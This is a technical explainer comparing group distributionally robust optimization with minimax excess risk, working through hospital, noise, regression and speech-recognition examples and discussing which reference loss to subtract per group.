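# Minimax Regret and Excess Risk versus Worst-Case Loss in Robust Learning

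## Loss, groups and the two worst-case objectives

Minimax excess risk is a rule for choosing one predictive model that has to work on several populations. A better-known rule for this, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), selects the model with the smallest expected loss on its worst population. Minimax excess risk first subtracts from each population's loss the lowest loss that any available model could reach on that population, then selects the model whose largest remainder is smallest. It applies Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule from statistical decision theory to machine learning. Minimax excess risk and group DRO can select different models even when the data and available models are the same.

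Both rules respond to a weakness of ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained an image classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds on 4,795 photographs, only 56 of which showed a waterbird against a land background. The classifier got 97.3% of test images right overall, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The same problem has higher stakes in medicine, where Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, motivate their work with a single classifier that predicts disease at several hospitals whose patients differ.

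### One prediction, two hospitals

Suppose that two hospitals want one model to predict whether a patient has a certain disease. Hospital A records a blood test that tracks the disease closely. Hospital B does not run the test. Its records hold age, blood pressure and the like, and the software fills in a typical value where the blood result would go. (The numbers below are invented for the illustration.)

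The *loss* is the penalty for a single prediction, here 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one. A *group* is one of the distributions on which the model must do well, such as the patients of hospital A. Other names for a group are "environment", "context" and "sub-population", and decision theorists call it a "state". The *risk* of a model f on a group g, written R_g(f), is its expected loss on that group, so a model that misdiagnoses 6% of hospital A's patients has R_A(f) = 6%.

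The *candidate set*, which decision theorists call the menu, contains the models that the learner may choose from. Ours has two models. The blood model relies on the blood test, and the age model relies on age and blood pressure, which both hospitals record. In practice the set is usually infinite, for instance all linear models. The learner must choose one model for both hospitals. Sagawa and colleagues assume that the training data carry group labels but that the finished model does not receive them, so it cannot switch rules according to the hospital.

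Some errors are unavoidable. The *Bayes risk* of a group is the lowest risk that any function of the available features could reach, however complicated. Say it is 4% at hospital A and 28% at hospital B, because many of B's patients have identical records but only some of them are ill. Bayes risk depends on which features are available, so B's would fall if the hospital began to run the blood test, even though its patients were the same.

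The *best achievable loss*, R_g*, is the lowest risk that any model in the candidate set reaches on group g. In our example it is 6% at A, from the blood model, and 30% at B, from the age model. It can never be lower than the Bayes risk, and here it is two percentage points higher at each hospital. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, explicitly allow for candidate sets in which no model attains the Bayes risk. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, instead use "Bayes risk" for the minimum within the candidate set, which is R_g* in our notation.

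*Excess risk* is the difference R_g(f) − R_g*. The age model misdiagnoses 20% of A's patients where 6% was possible, so its excess risk on A is 14 percentage points. Practitioners don't know R_g* in advance, so they have to subtract a substitute, such as an estimate or the loss of a baseline model. The *reference* is the number they subtract. For the rest of this section, the reference is the true R_g*.

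| Model | Risk at A | Risk at B | Worst risk | Excess at A | Excess at B | Worst excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood model | 6% | 32% | 32% | 0 points | 2 points | 2 points |
| Age model | 20% | 30% | 30% | 14 points | 0 points | 14 points |

### Three objectives

Ordinary training minimizes the average risk,

min_f Σ_g p_g R_g(f),

where p_g is group g's share of the data. Its sample version, which replaces each expectation by an average over the training examples, goes by the name of empirical risk minimization. The answer depends on the shares. With equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals, the blood model averages 19% and the age model 25%. The age model pulls ahead only once hospital B supplies more than seven eighths of the patients. Mo and colleagues count this dependence as a defect, because a model that suited the proportions in training may suit the proportions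 in use rather badly.

Group DRO drops the shares and looks only at the worst group:

min_f max_g R_g(f).

It chooses the age model, whose worst risk is 30% against 32%.

Minimax excess risk is the same expression with the subtraction inside the maximum:

min_f max_g [R_g(f) − R_g*].

This objective favors the blood model, whose worst excess is 2 points, compared with 14 for the other model. Agarwal and Zhang call the objective minimax regret optimization (MRO). It is also called minimax excess risk optimization (MERO) and min-max-regret (MMR).

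In the example, group DRO did 2 points better at hospital B but 14 points worse at hospital A. *Robust Learning in Heterogeneous Contexts* (Osama, Zachariah and Stoica, 2021) describes the general pattern, in which the worst-case rule can focus on a group whose error rate is high but barely depends on the choice of model, and ignore groups with low minimum error where the choice makes a large difference.

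### Why the subtraction matters only under the maximum

R_g* is a fixed number for each group. It does not depend on which model the learner ends up choosing, and one might therefore expect that subtracting it changes nothing. For the average this is right:

Σ_g p_g [R_g(f) − R_g*] = Σ_g p_g R_g(f) − Σ_g p_g R_g*.

The last sum does not contain f. With equal shares it comes to 18 points, so the averages of 19% and 25% become average excesses of 1 and 7 points, and the blood model is still 6 points better. Osama and colleagues state the general result that, for fixed group proportions, a model minimizes the average excess risk if and only if it minimizes the average risk. Training on average loss therefore already minimizes average excess risk, without requiring knowledge of any R_g*.

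The maximum behaves differently because the subtraction takes a different amount from each group, and this can change which group is worst. For the age model, the worst group is hospital B by raw risk, at 30%, but hospital A after the subtraction, at 14 points. If both references were equal to some number c, every model's worst case would drop by c and the ranking would not change, so only the difference between references affects the ranking. In the example, that difference is 24 points, far more than the learner can gain or lose by switching models.

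The two rules conflict only if the groups have different references and no single candidate is best everywhere. Suppose a third model misdiagnoses 6% at A and 30% at B, matching the best achievable loss at each hospital. Its worst excess risk is zero, and its worst risk is 30%, which no candidate can improve on because 30% is the best achievable at B. Both rules therefore accept this model, even though the references differ. Group DRO, however, scores it the same as the age model, which also has a worst risk of 30% but is much worse at A. Agarwal and Zhang prove that conflicts can occur with just two distributions and two candidates, where the group DRO choice has a worst excess risk of 0.21 and the minimax excess risk choice has 0.03.

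### Unknown proportions

So far the worst case has ranged over two hospitals, but a real patient population is more likely to be a blend, say 70% from A and 30% from B. The developer may not know the blend in advance. Researchers call the set of distributions over which the worst case runs the *ambiguity set* (or uncertainty set), and Sagawa and colleagues define theirs as all possible mixtures of the groups. Minimizing the worst-case loss over these infinitely many mixtures is the same as minimizing it over the groups alone.

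Write q_g for the weight of group g in a mixture, with weights that are never negative and sum to one. A model's risk on the mixture is Σ_g q_g R_g(f), which is a weighted average of its risks on the groups. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest member, and it equals that member when all the weight sits there. Hence

max_q Σ_q-weighted risk = max_g R_g(f),

where the left side runs over every mixture.

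The quantity on the left is max_q Σ_g q_g R_g(f). Sagawa and colleagues make the point in terms of linear programming, where an optimum always lies at a corner, and each corner here is a single group. Distributionally robust methods for choosing treatments use the same reduction. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) notes that when only the proportions of known subgroups are uncertain, the robust objective becomes a worst case over those subgroups. A developer who minimizes the worst-group risk therefore also minimizes the worst-case risk over all mixtures of the two hospitals.

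Excess risk on a mixture of groups depends on the reference used. The simpler option is to use each group's own reference, R_g*. The excess risk on the mixture is then Σ_g q_g [R_g(f) − R_g*], which is again a weighted average, so the same argument applies. Zhang and colleagues use this form to turn minimax excess risk into a problem that standard optimization methods can handle.

The other option treats the mixture as a single population and compares the model with the best single candidate for that mixture. On an even blend of A and B, the best candidate is the blood model, at 19%, whereas the average of the two references is 18%. The mixture's best loss cannot be lower than the average of the references, because the references use the best model for each hospital, while the mixture's best loss comes from using one model for both. Excess risk is therefore the same or smaller when measured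 against the mixture's best loss. For the age model on the even blend, it is 6 points instead of 7.

*Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) uses this inequality to prove, for squared error, that the equivalence also holds under the second option. A model's excess on any mixture is at most the weighted average of its excesses on the groups, which is at most the largest of them. Each group is itself a mixture, with all the weight on that group, so the largest value is attained. The age model's worst case over all mixtures is therefore still 14 points, when the whole population comes from A. The proof doesn't depend on squared error, so it also applies to the error rates used here.

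If the same test results point to different outcomes at a new hospital C, its patients may not be a mixture of A's and B's. Freni and colleagues show that, for squared error, the guarantee can extend somewhat beyond mixtures. They assume that the recorded features have the same distribution everywhere, and that the expected outcome at C, given a patient's features, is a fixed weighted average of the expected outcomes at the known hospitals. If the candidate set also contains all such averages, the worst excess risk over the known hospitals bounds the excess risk at C, even when C's outcomes are noisier than any seen before. The worst squared error over the known hospitals may not bound the squared error at C, because extra noise there adds directly to the loss. Hospitals A and B would not meet these demanding conditions, because the blood result varies at A and is constant at B. Mo and colleagues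 instead treat the observed groups as a sample from a larger population of groups, which makes sense when there are many of them. They apply their method to kidney transplant data from hundreds of centres.

### Two meanings of regret

Much of the literature follows Savage in calling excess risk "regret", but the word already has another meaning in online learning. There, a program makes a series of decisions and suffers a loss after each one, and its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed decision in hindsight. Excess risk is instead measured for one finished model on one distribution.

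Zhang and colleagues renamed the objective for this reason, replacing "regret" with "excess risk". The two meanings of "regret" can be confused because they appear together. For example, Agarwal and Zhang compute their minimax regret model with a "no-regret" algorithm, which adjusts the weights on the distributions round by round. In "no-regret", the word has its online meaning.

### The question

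In the example, subtracting R_g* from each group's loss raises accuracy at hospital A by 14 points, because hospital B's poor records no longer determine the choice of model. Accuracy at B falls by 2 points, and patients there may object even though most of the 32% error rate was unavoidable. The learner also has to estimate R_g* for every group from data. Because R_g* is a minimum over the candidate set, adding a model that nobody would deploy can change the R_g* values and therefore the choice between the other models. Agarwal and Zhang themselves describe a case in which they think group DRO, rather than their own rule, arguably makes the right choice. Whether the subtraction is worthwhile depends on why the groups' losses differ.

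## Telling when noise has taken over worst-case training

In the hospital example, group DRO selected the model that suited hospital B, which had the poor records. Agarwal and Zhang's two-distribution example shows how noise causes this kind of error, and it is small enough to work out by hand.

### Guessing one number for two groups

The task is to predict an outcome without any features, so each model is a constant. Outcomes in group 1 always equal 0.1. Outcomes in group 2 are 0 or 1 with equal probability, so their mean is 0.5. The loss is squared error, and the two candidate models are 0.3 and 0.6.

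On group 1, the guess 0.3 is always off by 0.2, so its risk is 0.04, and the guess 0.6 is always off by 0.5, so its risk is 0.25. On group 2, the guess 0.3 is off by 0.3 on half of the tosses and by 0.7 on the other half, so its risk is (0.09 + 0.49)/2 = 0.29. The same calculation gives a risk of 0.26 for the guess 0.6.

| Guess | Risk, group 1 | Risk, group 2 | Worst risk | Excess, group 1 | Excess, group 2 | Worst excess |
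|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

Group DRO chooses 0.6, which is 0.03 better on group 2 and 0.21 worse on group 1. Minimax excess risk chooses 0.3.

The risk of a guess c on group 2 is (c − 0.5)² + 0.25. The 0.25 is the coin's variance, which is the same for every guess. Without it, group 2's risk would be 0.04 for the guess 0.3 and 0.01 for the guess 0.6. The worst risk across groups would then be 0.04 for 0.3 and 0.25 for 0.6, so group DRO would choose 0.3 too.

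*Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (Hastings, Jung and colleagues, 2024) splits the risk of any model under squared error in the same way. The risk is the average squared distance between the model's prediction and the true expected outcome given the features, plus the average variance of the outcome given the features. This variance differs between distributions, so a noisy distribution can have the largest risk even when the model's predictions there nearly match the expected outcomes.

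### Turning up the noise

With only two candidates, the result might look like an accident of the numbers. So allow every constant between 0 and 1, and let group 2 keep its mean of 0.5 but have any noise variance s. The two risks are

R_1(c) = (c − 0.1)² and R_2(c) = (c − 0.5)² + s.

Only guesses between 0.1 and 0.5 matter, since any guess outside that range is worse for both groups than the nearer end of it. Inside the range, a higher guess raises the risk on group 1 and lowers it on group 2. The larger of the two is therefore smallest where they are equal, if they cross at all:

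(c − 0.1)² = (c − 0.5)² + s, so 0.8c − 0.24 = s, so c = 0.3 + 1.25s.

This is the group DRO answer until it reaches 0.5, at s = 0.16. With more noise, the risks no longer cross in the range. The answer stays at 0.5 because group 1's risk there is 0.16, which is below s, and no guess can lower group 2's risk any further.

Minimax excess risk subtracts the references R_1* = 0 and R_2* = s from the two groups' risks, which leaves (c − 0.1)² and (c − 0.5)². These are equal at c = 0.3 for any s, and the excess risk there is 0.04 on each group.

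The table shows what happens to group DRO, whose answer is also the guess with the lowest average risk on the worst mixture of the two groups. One column gives group 2's weight in that mixture.

| Noise variance s | Group DRO answer | Weight on group 2 | Excess, group 1 | Excess, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 50% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.08 | 0.4 | 75% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.16 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.16 | 0 |
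| 0.25 (fair coin) | 0.5 | 100% | 0.16 | 0 |

Excess risk rises well before noise takes over completely. At s = 0.08, half the critical value, group 1's excess risk has already more than doubled.

Once s reaches 0.16, deleting group 1's data would not change the model. With the fair coin, group 1's outcome could be any number from 0 to 1 instead of 0.1, and group DRO would still predict 0.5, because the squared distance from 0.5 to any such number is at most 0.25.

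### The takeover condition

The same test works for any loss and any candidate set. Let f_k be the model with the lowest risk on group k. Group k dictates the solution if f_k already gives every other group a lower raw loss than it gives group k:

R_g(f_k) < R_k* for every other group g.

Every model has a risk of at least R_k* on group k, so its worst risk is also at least R_k*. The worst risk of f_k is exactly R_k*, so no model has a lower worst risk. The hospital example meets the condition because the age model is the best one for hospital B and has a higher risk there (30%) than at A (20%). The condition holds even though a different model could have reduced the risk at A to 6%.

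Mo and colleagues derive the condition for linear regression. Suppose that group g has best coefficients β_g, and that σ_g² is the mean squared error that remains when a linear model uses them. The risk of group k's coefficients on group g is then

R_g(β_k) = d_g(β_k, β_g) + σ_g²,

where d_g is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions on group g. Group DRO collapses to β_k if σ_k² is at least as large as this risk for every other group. In the guessing example the condition is s ≥ 0.16 + 0, which agrees with the calculation above. The remaining error σ_k² need not be noise in the strict sense, because it includes any pattern that a linear model cannot capture. A group can therefore take over simply because the candidate models are too crude for it.

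The σ_g² terms cancel under minimax excess risk. Mo and colleagues show that, if the features have the same covariance matrix in every group, the solution is the centre of the smallest ellipsoid that encloses all the groups' coefficients. In the guessing example, this is the midpoint between 0.1 and 0.5. No single group can determine the solution by itself unless all groups have the same best coefficients. A group whose coefficients lie strictly inside the ellipsoid has no effect on the solution, but its excess risk is already below the worst.

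### When the two rules agree

When all groups have the same best achievable loss, the two rules give the same ranking, and the takeover condition is also harmless. The condition requires f_k's loss on every other group to be no higher than R_k*. Since R_k* is also the best achievable loss for those groups, f_k can meet the condition only if it is the best model for them too.

Both rules also accept a model that is best for every group, but only when the risks are known exactly. With finite samples, they can give different answers. Suppose that group 1 always yields 0.5 and group 2 is still a fair coin, so that 0.5 is the best guess for both. If 56 of 100 sampled tosses come up 1, group 2 has a sample mean of 0.56 and a sample variance of about 0.25. That variance gives group 2 the higher loss, so group DRO gives 0.56, which includes all of the noisy group's sampling error. Minimax excess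 risk, with references computed from the same sample, gives 0.53.

Agarwal and Zhang find a related gap in convergence rates. For squared error and a convex candidate set, the sampling error in their guarantee for minimax excess risk shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. By contrast, they show that the worst-case risk of a model trained by distributionally robust optimization cannot in general approach its optimum faster than 1/√n.

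### Speech recognition in several languages

In a real system nobody knows the noise levels, so we can detect a takeover only by its effects. The most detailed case comes from speech recognition. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) trained models to transcribe six languages each, and treated each language as a group.

Their training loss, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct transcript. That probability is summed over all the ways of aligning the transcript with the audio. Longer recordings usually have a higher CTC loss, even when the transcript contains few errors. The languages also differ in their speakers and acoustics, so the part of the loss that no model can remove probably differs too. Bartelds and colleagues found that group DRO gave a large weight to Spanish, which had many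 long recordings, although it was among the languages that the models transcribed best.

They drew five sets of six languages from a public benchmark, mixing easy and hard ones, with one hour of training audio per language. They repeated the experiment with more data for two of the sets. They fine-tuned two pretrained speech models, XLS-R and MMS, on each of the resulting seven datasets, which makes 14 settings. They measured the character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters as a percentage of the correct transcript's length and can exceed 100%.

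Group DRO is meant only to help the worst group, yet compared with ordinary training it raised the worst language's error rate in 7 of the 14 settings and the average error rate in all 14. In the most extreme case, MMS on the second set with extra data, the worst language's error rate rose from 66.9% to 105.4% and the average from 19.5% to 38.8%.

The comparison is not quite clean, because the ordinary models used a new batching scheme that equalizes the total length of audio, and the group DRO models did not. One of the ablations helps here. On the fifth set, Bartelds and colleagues combined the new batching with group DRO's way of updating the weights. The worst language's error rate was 102.1% with MMS and 194.2% with XLS-R, against 90.0% and 114.8% for ordinary training. Unequal lengths between batches therefore cannot be the whole explanation. (This variant adds up the losses in a batch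 instead of averaging them, which makes the weights move faster at a given step size and may have contributed to the collapse.)

Group DRO multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows with the group's loss, then rescales the weights to sum to one. If one language's loss is always the highest, its share grows with every update until the others have almost nothing. This is roughly what happened on the fifth set with XLS-R, where a single language held nearly all the weight for long periods. Yet group DRO still reduced the worst language's error in this run from 114.8% to 92.9%, while the average error rose from 29.9% to 36.8%. Concentrated weights alone therefore do not prove that worst-case training has failed to improve the worst group.

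Bartelds and colleagues write that the ideal loss would subtract each group's irreducible loss and correct for length, but they considered the irreducible loss too hard to estimate for speech. Their method, CTC-DRO, instead keeps the equal-length batches and slows the growth of each weight as it gets larger. For fixed losses, the weights settle where each weight plus a constant α is proportional to the group's loss, so a group no longer gets all the weight just by having the highest loss. CTC-DRO had a lower worst-language error than both ordinary training and group DRO in all 14 settings, and reduced it by up to 47.1% relative to ordinary training. Developers can therefore limit a takeover without subtracting the irreducible loss. But the method does not separate noise from avoidable error, and a language with a large irreducible loss still gets extra weight for as long as training continues.

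### Wrong labels and outliers

Poor results from group DRO can have other causes. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports that group DRO's worst-group accuracy on the waterbird photographs fell from 90.6% to 52.2% when 30% of the labels were wrong. This noise affected all groups, so the drop is at best indirect evidence that one group took over training. The accuracy of AFR, another method that relies on training losses, fell almost as far, from 88.3% to 52.9%.

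Hastings and colleagues cite Zhai and colleagues (2021), who attributed group DRO's instability on large tasks to its sensitivity to outliers. A few extreme examples can inflate a group's loss even if the rest of the group is easy to predict. Subtracting a reference loss would not necessarily fix this.

### Patients with different tests

Medical data match hospitals A and B more closely. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, define a group as the patients who had the same combination of tests. They prove that extra tests cannot raise the best achievable loss if the patients come from the same population and the model can ignore the extra tests.

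Because the true references are unknown in medical records, they also built an artificial dataset. All the simulated patients came from one distribution with three possible diagnoses, and the four groups differed only in which tests they recorded. The largest group, with 4,000 patients, had very noisy tests and a best achievable loss of 1.01, hardly better than the 1.10 of a model that ignores the tests altogether. The smallest, with 100 patients, had the clearest tests and a best achievable loss of 0.15. (The loss here is the log loss, for which the noise level is the entropy of the diagnosis given the tests.)

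Group DRO left the smallest group 0.51 above its best achievable loss and the largest group only 0.02 above. Adding these gaps to each group's best achievable loss gives raw losses of about 0.66 and 1.03. The largest group still had the worst raw loss, although it had almost no room to improve.

Training on excess risk, with references estimated from the data, reduced the worst excess from 0.51 to 0.39 on average over six runs. The results varied a good deal between runs, with standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.09. The difference was clearer when the groups had no tests in common. The worst excess then fell from 0.27 to 0.12 with 100 patients in the rarest group, and from 0.46 to 0.20 with 30. When Konti and colleagues made the group sizes extremely unequal in the first design, the two objectives performed about the same (0.67 and 0.65). They explain that excess loss "helps when it changes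 which group is the worst", and in this case the rarest group also had the highest raw loss, so both objectives concentrated on it.

Konti and colleagues found no clear benefit from excess risk on real records. In a US health survey, the estimated references ranged only from 0.24 to 0.28, and the worst excess was 0.28 with group DRO and 0.26 with excess risk. On heart disease data from four hospitals, the references differed more, but excess risk did worse, with a worst excess of 0.28 against 0.20 for group DRO. Konti and colleagues attribute this to unreliable references for the smallest hospitals. For the Swiss hospital, with 123 patients, a safety margin for sampling error had lowered the reference from 0.24 to 0.08. A reference that is too low makes a group look as if it could still improve, so the group can get undue weight, as noisy groups do under group DRO.

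The heart disease result is also hard to interpret because each method did better on the measure that the other was minimizing. Excess risk training had the lower worst raw loss (0.56 against 0.59), while group DRO had the lower worst excess. The excess figures also depend on the same doubtful references, and the dataset has only 920 patients.

### Reading a training log

A developer can look for a takeover in the group weights and losses recorded during worst-case training. Typically, one group's weight is close to 1, its loss has stopped falling, and the other groups' losses are rising. All three signs need to be present. If the heavily weighted group's loss is still falling, group DRO is working as intended. If the other groups' losses are not rising, the same model may suit every group, in which case the takeover does no harm.

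The losses should come from held-out data, because a large network can memorize wrong labels and bring its training loss close to zero even on a very noisy group. Averaging the group weights over many updates also helps, since they swung between values near 0 and near 1 in the speech experiments.

A flat loss can also mean that the learning rate is too low or that the group needs more training. To check, the developer can train a separate model on the suspect group alone and evaluate it on held-out data from every group. If this model does much better on the suspect group than the shared model did, the group still had room to improve and its weight was probably justified. If it does no better, and its loss is higher on the suspect group than on any other group, the takeover condition appears to hold. The developer can then estimate how much the takeover has hurt the other groups by training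 a separate model on each and comparing its loss with the shared model's.

This check is least reliable for small groups, because their separate models may be poor. In Konti and colleagues' simulation with extremely unequal group sizes, separate models had a worst excess risk of 0.83, compared with 0.65 for a shared model trained on excess risk. A small group's loss may therefore look like noise when the group has too little data to train a good model alone.

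## Choosing what to subtract from each group's loss

Once a noisy group has taken over training, the developer can correct for it by subtracting a reference from each group's loss. The best achievable loss R_g* is only one possible reference. Write b_g for whatever number the developer subtracts for group g. The objective is then

min_f max_g [R_g(f) − b_g],

and group DRO is the case where every b_g is zero. A different reference hardly affects the computation. Freni and colleagues, who train random forests on such objectives, note that it changes one constant per group and leaves the type of optimization problem the same. But it can change the resulting model a great deal.

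| Reference | What a small worst case guarantees each group | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (group DRO) | A low loss | Nothing beyond the model's own losses |
| Best achievable loss, R_g* | A loss close to that of the best candidate for this group alone | The lowest loss in the candidate set, for each group |
| Bayes risk | A loss close to the group's noise level | The noise level of each group |
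| Loss of a null predictor | An improvement over having no model | How much the outcomes vary in each group |
| Loss of an existing model | An improvement over the model already in use | That model's loss on each group |

A null predictor ignores the features and predicts the same value for everyone, usually the average outcome. The developer can easily estimate its loss, or the loss of an existing model, by averaging over the data. R_g* and the Bayes risk are minima, so estimating them takes extra training or assumptions.

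### Three answers to one regression problem

Suppose that a single feature x has mean 0 and variance 1 in two groups, and that the outcome is a slope times x plus noise. The slope is 1 in group 1 and 3 in group 2, and the noise variances are 1 and 5. The candidate models predict θx, where θ can be any number. With squared error, the two risks are

R_1(θ) = (θ − 1)² + 1 and R_2(θ) = (θ − 3)² + 5.

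Group DRO gives a slope of θ = 3. Group 2's risk is at least 5 for every model and equals 5 only at θ = 3. Group 1's risk at θ = 3 is also 4 + 1 = 5, so the worst risk is 5 at this slope and larger at every other. Group 2 therefore just meets the takeover condition.

Minimax excess risk gives θ = 2. Subtracting each group's best achievable loss, 1 and 5 respectively, leaves (θ − 1)² and (θ − 3)². Both equal 1 at θ = 2, and moving θ in either direction increases one of them.

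With the null predictor as the reference, the answer is θ = 1. The average outcome is zero in both groups, so the null predictor is θ = 0, with losses of 2 and 14. Subtracting these leaves θ² − 2θ for group 1 and θ² − 6θ for group 2. For any positive θ, group 1's value is larger, and it is lowest at θ = 1, where it equals −1. A negative θ makes both values positive, which is worse than predicting zero.

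| Slope | Risk, group 1 | Risk, group 2 | Excess, group 1 | Excess, group 2 | Gain over null, group 1 | Gain over null, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (null reference) | 1 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 (minimax excess risk) | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 (group DRO) | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | −3 | 9 |

Group DRO's model is worse for group 1 than no model. Minimax excess risk is better, but group 1 still gains nothing from the features, while group 2 gains 8. With the null reference, both groups benefit somewhat, but group 2 has an avoidable loss of 4.

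The noise variance is part of both the null predictor's loss and the model's, so it cancels and doesn't explain the difference between the slopes of 1 and 2. Both answers would stay the same if group 2's noise variance were 50. But the null predictor's loss also includes the squared slope, which measures how much the feature could help. More is therefore subtracted where the feature is more useful, and the worst group tends to be the one where the feature is least useful.

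### Maximin effects

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2015), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, introduced this objective for linear regression. They maximize the explained variance of the worst group, where explained variance is the null predictor's loss minus the model's loss. This is the same as minimizing the largest R_g(f) − R_g(0). They chose the null predictor because a forecaster would like to avoid doing worse than a constant prediction. (They also describe the objective as a form of minimax regret, with regret measured against the zero prediction instead of the best candidate.)

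Meinshausen and Bühlmann were concerned with large datasets in which a relationship may hold for a while and then disappear. In one example, they forecast the euro–dollar exchange rate a minute ahead from the last five minutes of returns on twelve financial futures. They first used ordinary least squares, fitting only 60 coefficients to more than half a million observations. Its predictions were good early in the training period but then deteriorated, and they were much worse on the test data. They then split the training period into three equal blocks and maximized the explained variance in the worst one. The resulting model performed more evenly, and about as well on the test data as in training. This is only one example, and they describe the division into three blocks as rather arbitrary.

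Maximin effects are conservative when groups disagree. If we add a third group with a slope of 11 to groups with slopes of 1 and 3, the maximin slope stays at 1, whereas the minimax excess risk slope moves from 2 to 6. Meinshausen and Bühlmann consider this stability an advantage, since the extra group may be an error or an outlier. They prove that adding groups either leaves the maximin coefficients unchanged or pulls them closer to zero. This pull can be too strong. If the third group has a slope of −1 instead, the maximin slope is 0, so the feature has no effect on the model's predictions. Mo and colleagues point out that a single group in which the features have no predictive value has the same effect, however useful the features are in other groups.

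The maximin prediction also depends on what counts as "no model". Suppose that x is a patient's earlier blood pressure and y the later one, both measured from their averages, and that the slopes in two groups are 0.5 and 1.5. If the developer predicts y directly, "no model" means predicting the average pressure, and the maximin prediction is 0.5x. The developer could equally well predict the change, y − x, for which the slopes are −0.5 and 0.5. "No model" then means predicting the patient's earlier pressure, and the maximin prediction is no change, which corresponds to a later pressure of x. Minimax excess risk predicts a later pressure of x in both versions. Mo and colleagues prove that adding the same linear effect to every group shifts the answers of minimax excess risk and group DRO by exactly that effect, while maximin effects lack this property.

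Mo and colleagues also compared the objectives on the records of 41,799 kidney transplant patients at 100 US centres, predicting the time until the transplant failed or the patient died. On the original data, the choice of reference hardly mattered, as all the methods had similar worst excess risks, with ordinary training slightly ahead. They then altered the data of the centre with the largest regression residuals. When they added random noise to its outcomes, group DRO's worst excess risk rose much faster than that of the other methods. When they changed how its features affected the outcome, ordinary training and maximin did considerably worse. Minimax excess risk did at least as well as the others under both changes, but it was judged on the quantity it minimizes, and in their simulations each method did about best on its own measure.

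### Balls and hulls

The slope example extends to several features if their covariance matrix is the same in every group. We can then rescale and combine the features so that each has variance 1 and no two are correlated. If a linear model has coefficients θ and the best coefficients for group g are β_g, the model's excess risk on that group is the squared distance |θ − β_g|².

In these coordinates, the ellipsoid from the previous section becomes the smallest ball that contains all the β_g, and the minimax excess risk solution is the centre of that ball.

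The maximin answer is the point nearest zero in the *convex hull* of the β_g, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For two slopes the hull is the interval between them, and for three points in a plane it is a triangle. To see why the nearest point is optimal, call it β_0 and write the gain of θ over the null predictor on group g as

2θ·β_g − |θ|².

Because β_0 is the hull's nearest point to zero, the whole hull lies on or beyond the plane through β_0 perpendicular to the line from zero. So β_0·β_g ≥ |β_0|² for every group, and the model β_0 gains at least 2|β_0|² − |β_0|² = |β_0|² on each of them. No other model θ can have a better worst case. Since β_0 is a weighted average of the β_g, the same weighted average of θ's gains is 2θ·β_0 − |θ|² = |β_0|² − |θ − β_0|², which is at most |β_0|². So θ gains |β_0|² or less on at least one group.

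Meinshausen and Bühlmann give an example with two features. The first feature's coefficient is always 1, and the second's, η, is spread evenly between −4 and 6. The hull is the segment from (1, −4) to (1, 6). Its nearest point to zero is (1, 0), so the maximin model drops the feature whose effect changes sign, and gains exactly 1 for every η. The smallest ball containing the segment is centred on (1, 1), which is also the ordinary least squares solution in this example. Its gain is 2η, which ranges from −8 to 12. Minimax excess risk therefore reduces the largest excess from 36 to 25, but leaves some groups much worse off than with no model.

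Mo and colleagues show that the minimax excess model's worst-group gain falls short of the best possible worst-group gain by at most the model's own worst excess risk. The bound holds with equality in the slope example, where the worst-group gain is 0 instead of 1 and the worst excess is 1. If the groups are so similar that the worst excess is small, the developer loses little by choosing either reference.

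### When the reference is a model already in use

The same geometry works if we replace the null predictor with any existing model. If that model has coefficients β_old, we measure from β_old instead of from zero, and the optimal model is the point in the hull nearest to β_old. In the slope example, an existing slope of 5 leads to an optimal slope of 3, and an existing slope of 0 leads to 1. An existing slope of 1.7 stays the same because it already lies between the groups' slopes, so any change would harm one of the groups.

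Meinshausen and Bühlmann reject baselines inside the hull for this reason, since the problem becomes trivial. The difficulty is not confined to linear models. Suppose that ordinary training produced the existing model f_old, so that f_old minimizes the average risk Σ_g p_g R_g(f) over the candidate set. Then, for every candidate f,

Σ_g p_g [R_g(f) − R_g(f_old)] ≥ 0.

If an average is zero or more, at least one of its terms must be zero or more. So no candidate can improve on f_old for every group at once. Since f_old has a worst case of zero, a developer who uses it as the reference will get back either f_old or another model with the same worst case.

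An existing model is a useful reference only if some candidate can beat it in every group. This may be possible if the existing model is out of date, lacks some of the current features or was trained on a different population. Otherwise, improving the worst-served group means doing worse in another group, and a rule that subtracts the existing model's loss cannot select a candidate that does this.

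### Noise or a poor fit

For squared error, we can say exactly how the Bayes risk differs from R_g* as a reference. Let m_g(x) be the true expected outcome in group g for features x. Because the noise averages zero at every x, the risk splits into the same two parts as in the guessing example:

R_g(f) = E_g[(f − m_g)²] + v_g,

where v_g is the average noise variance and therefore the Bayes risk. Subtracting v_g leaves the mean squared distance between the model and the true expected outcome.

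R_g* contains v_g as well, plus the squared distance that remains for the best candidate. This remainder is the group's *approximation error*, a_g = min_h E_g[(h − m_g)²], with the minimum taken over the candidate set. So

R_g(f) − R_g* = E_g[(f − m_g)²] − a_g.

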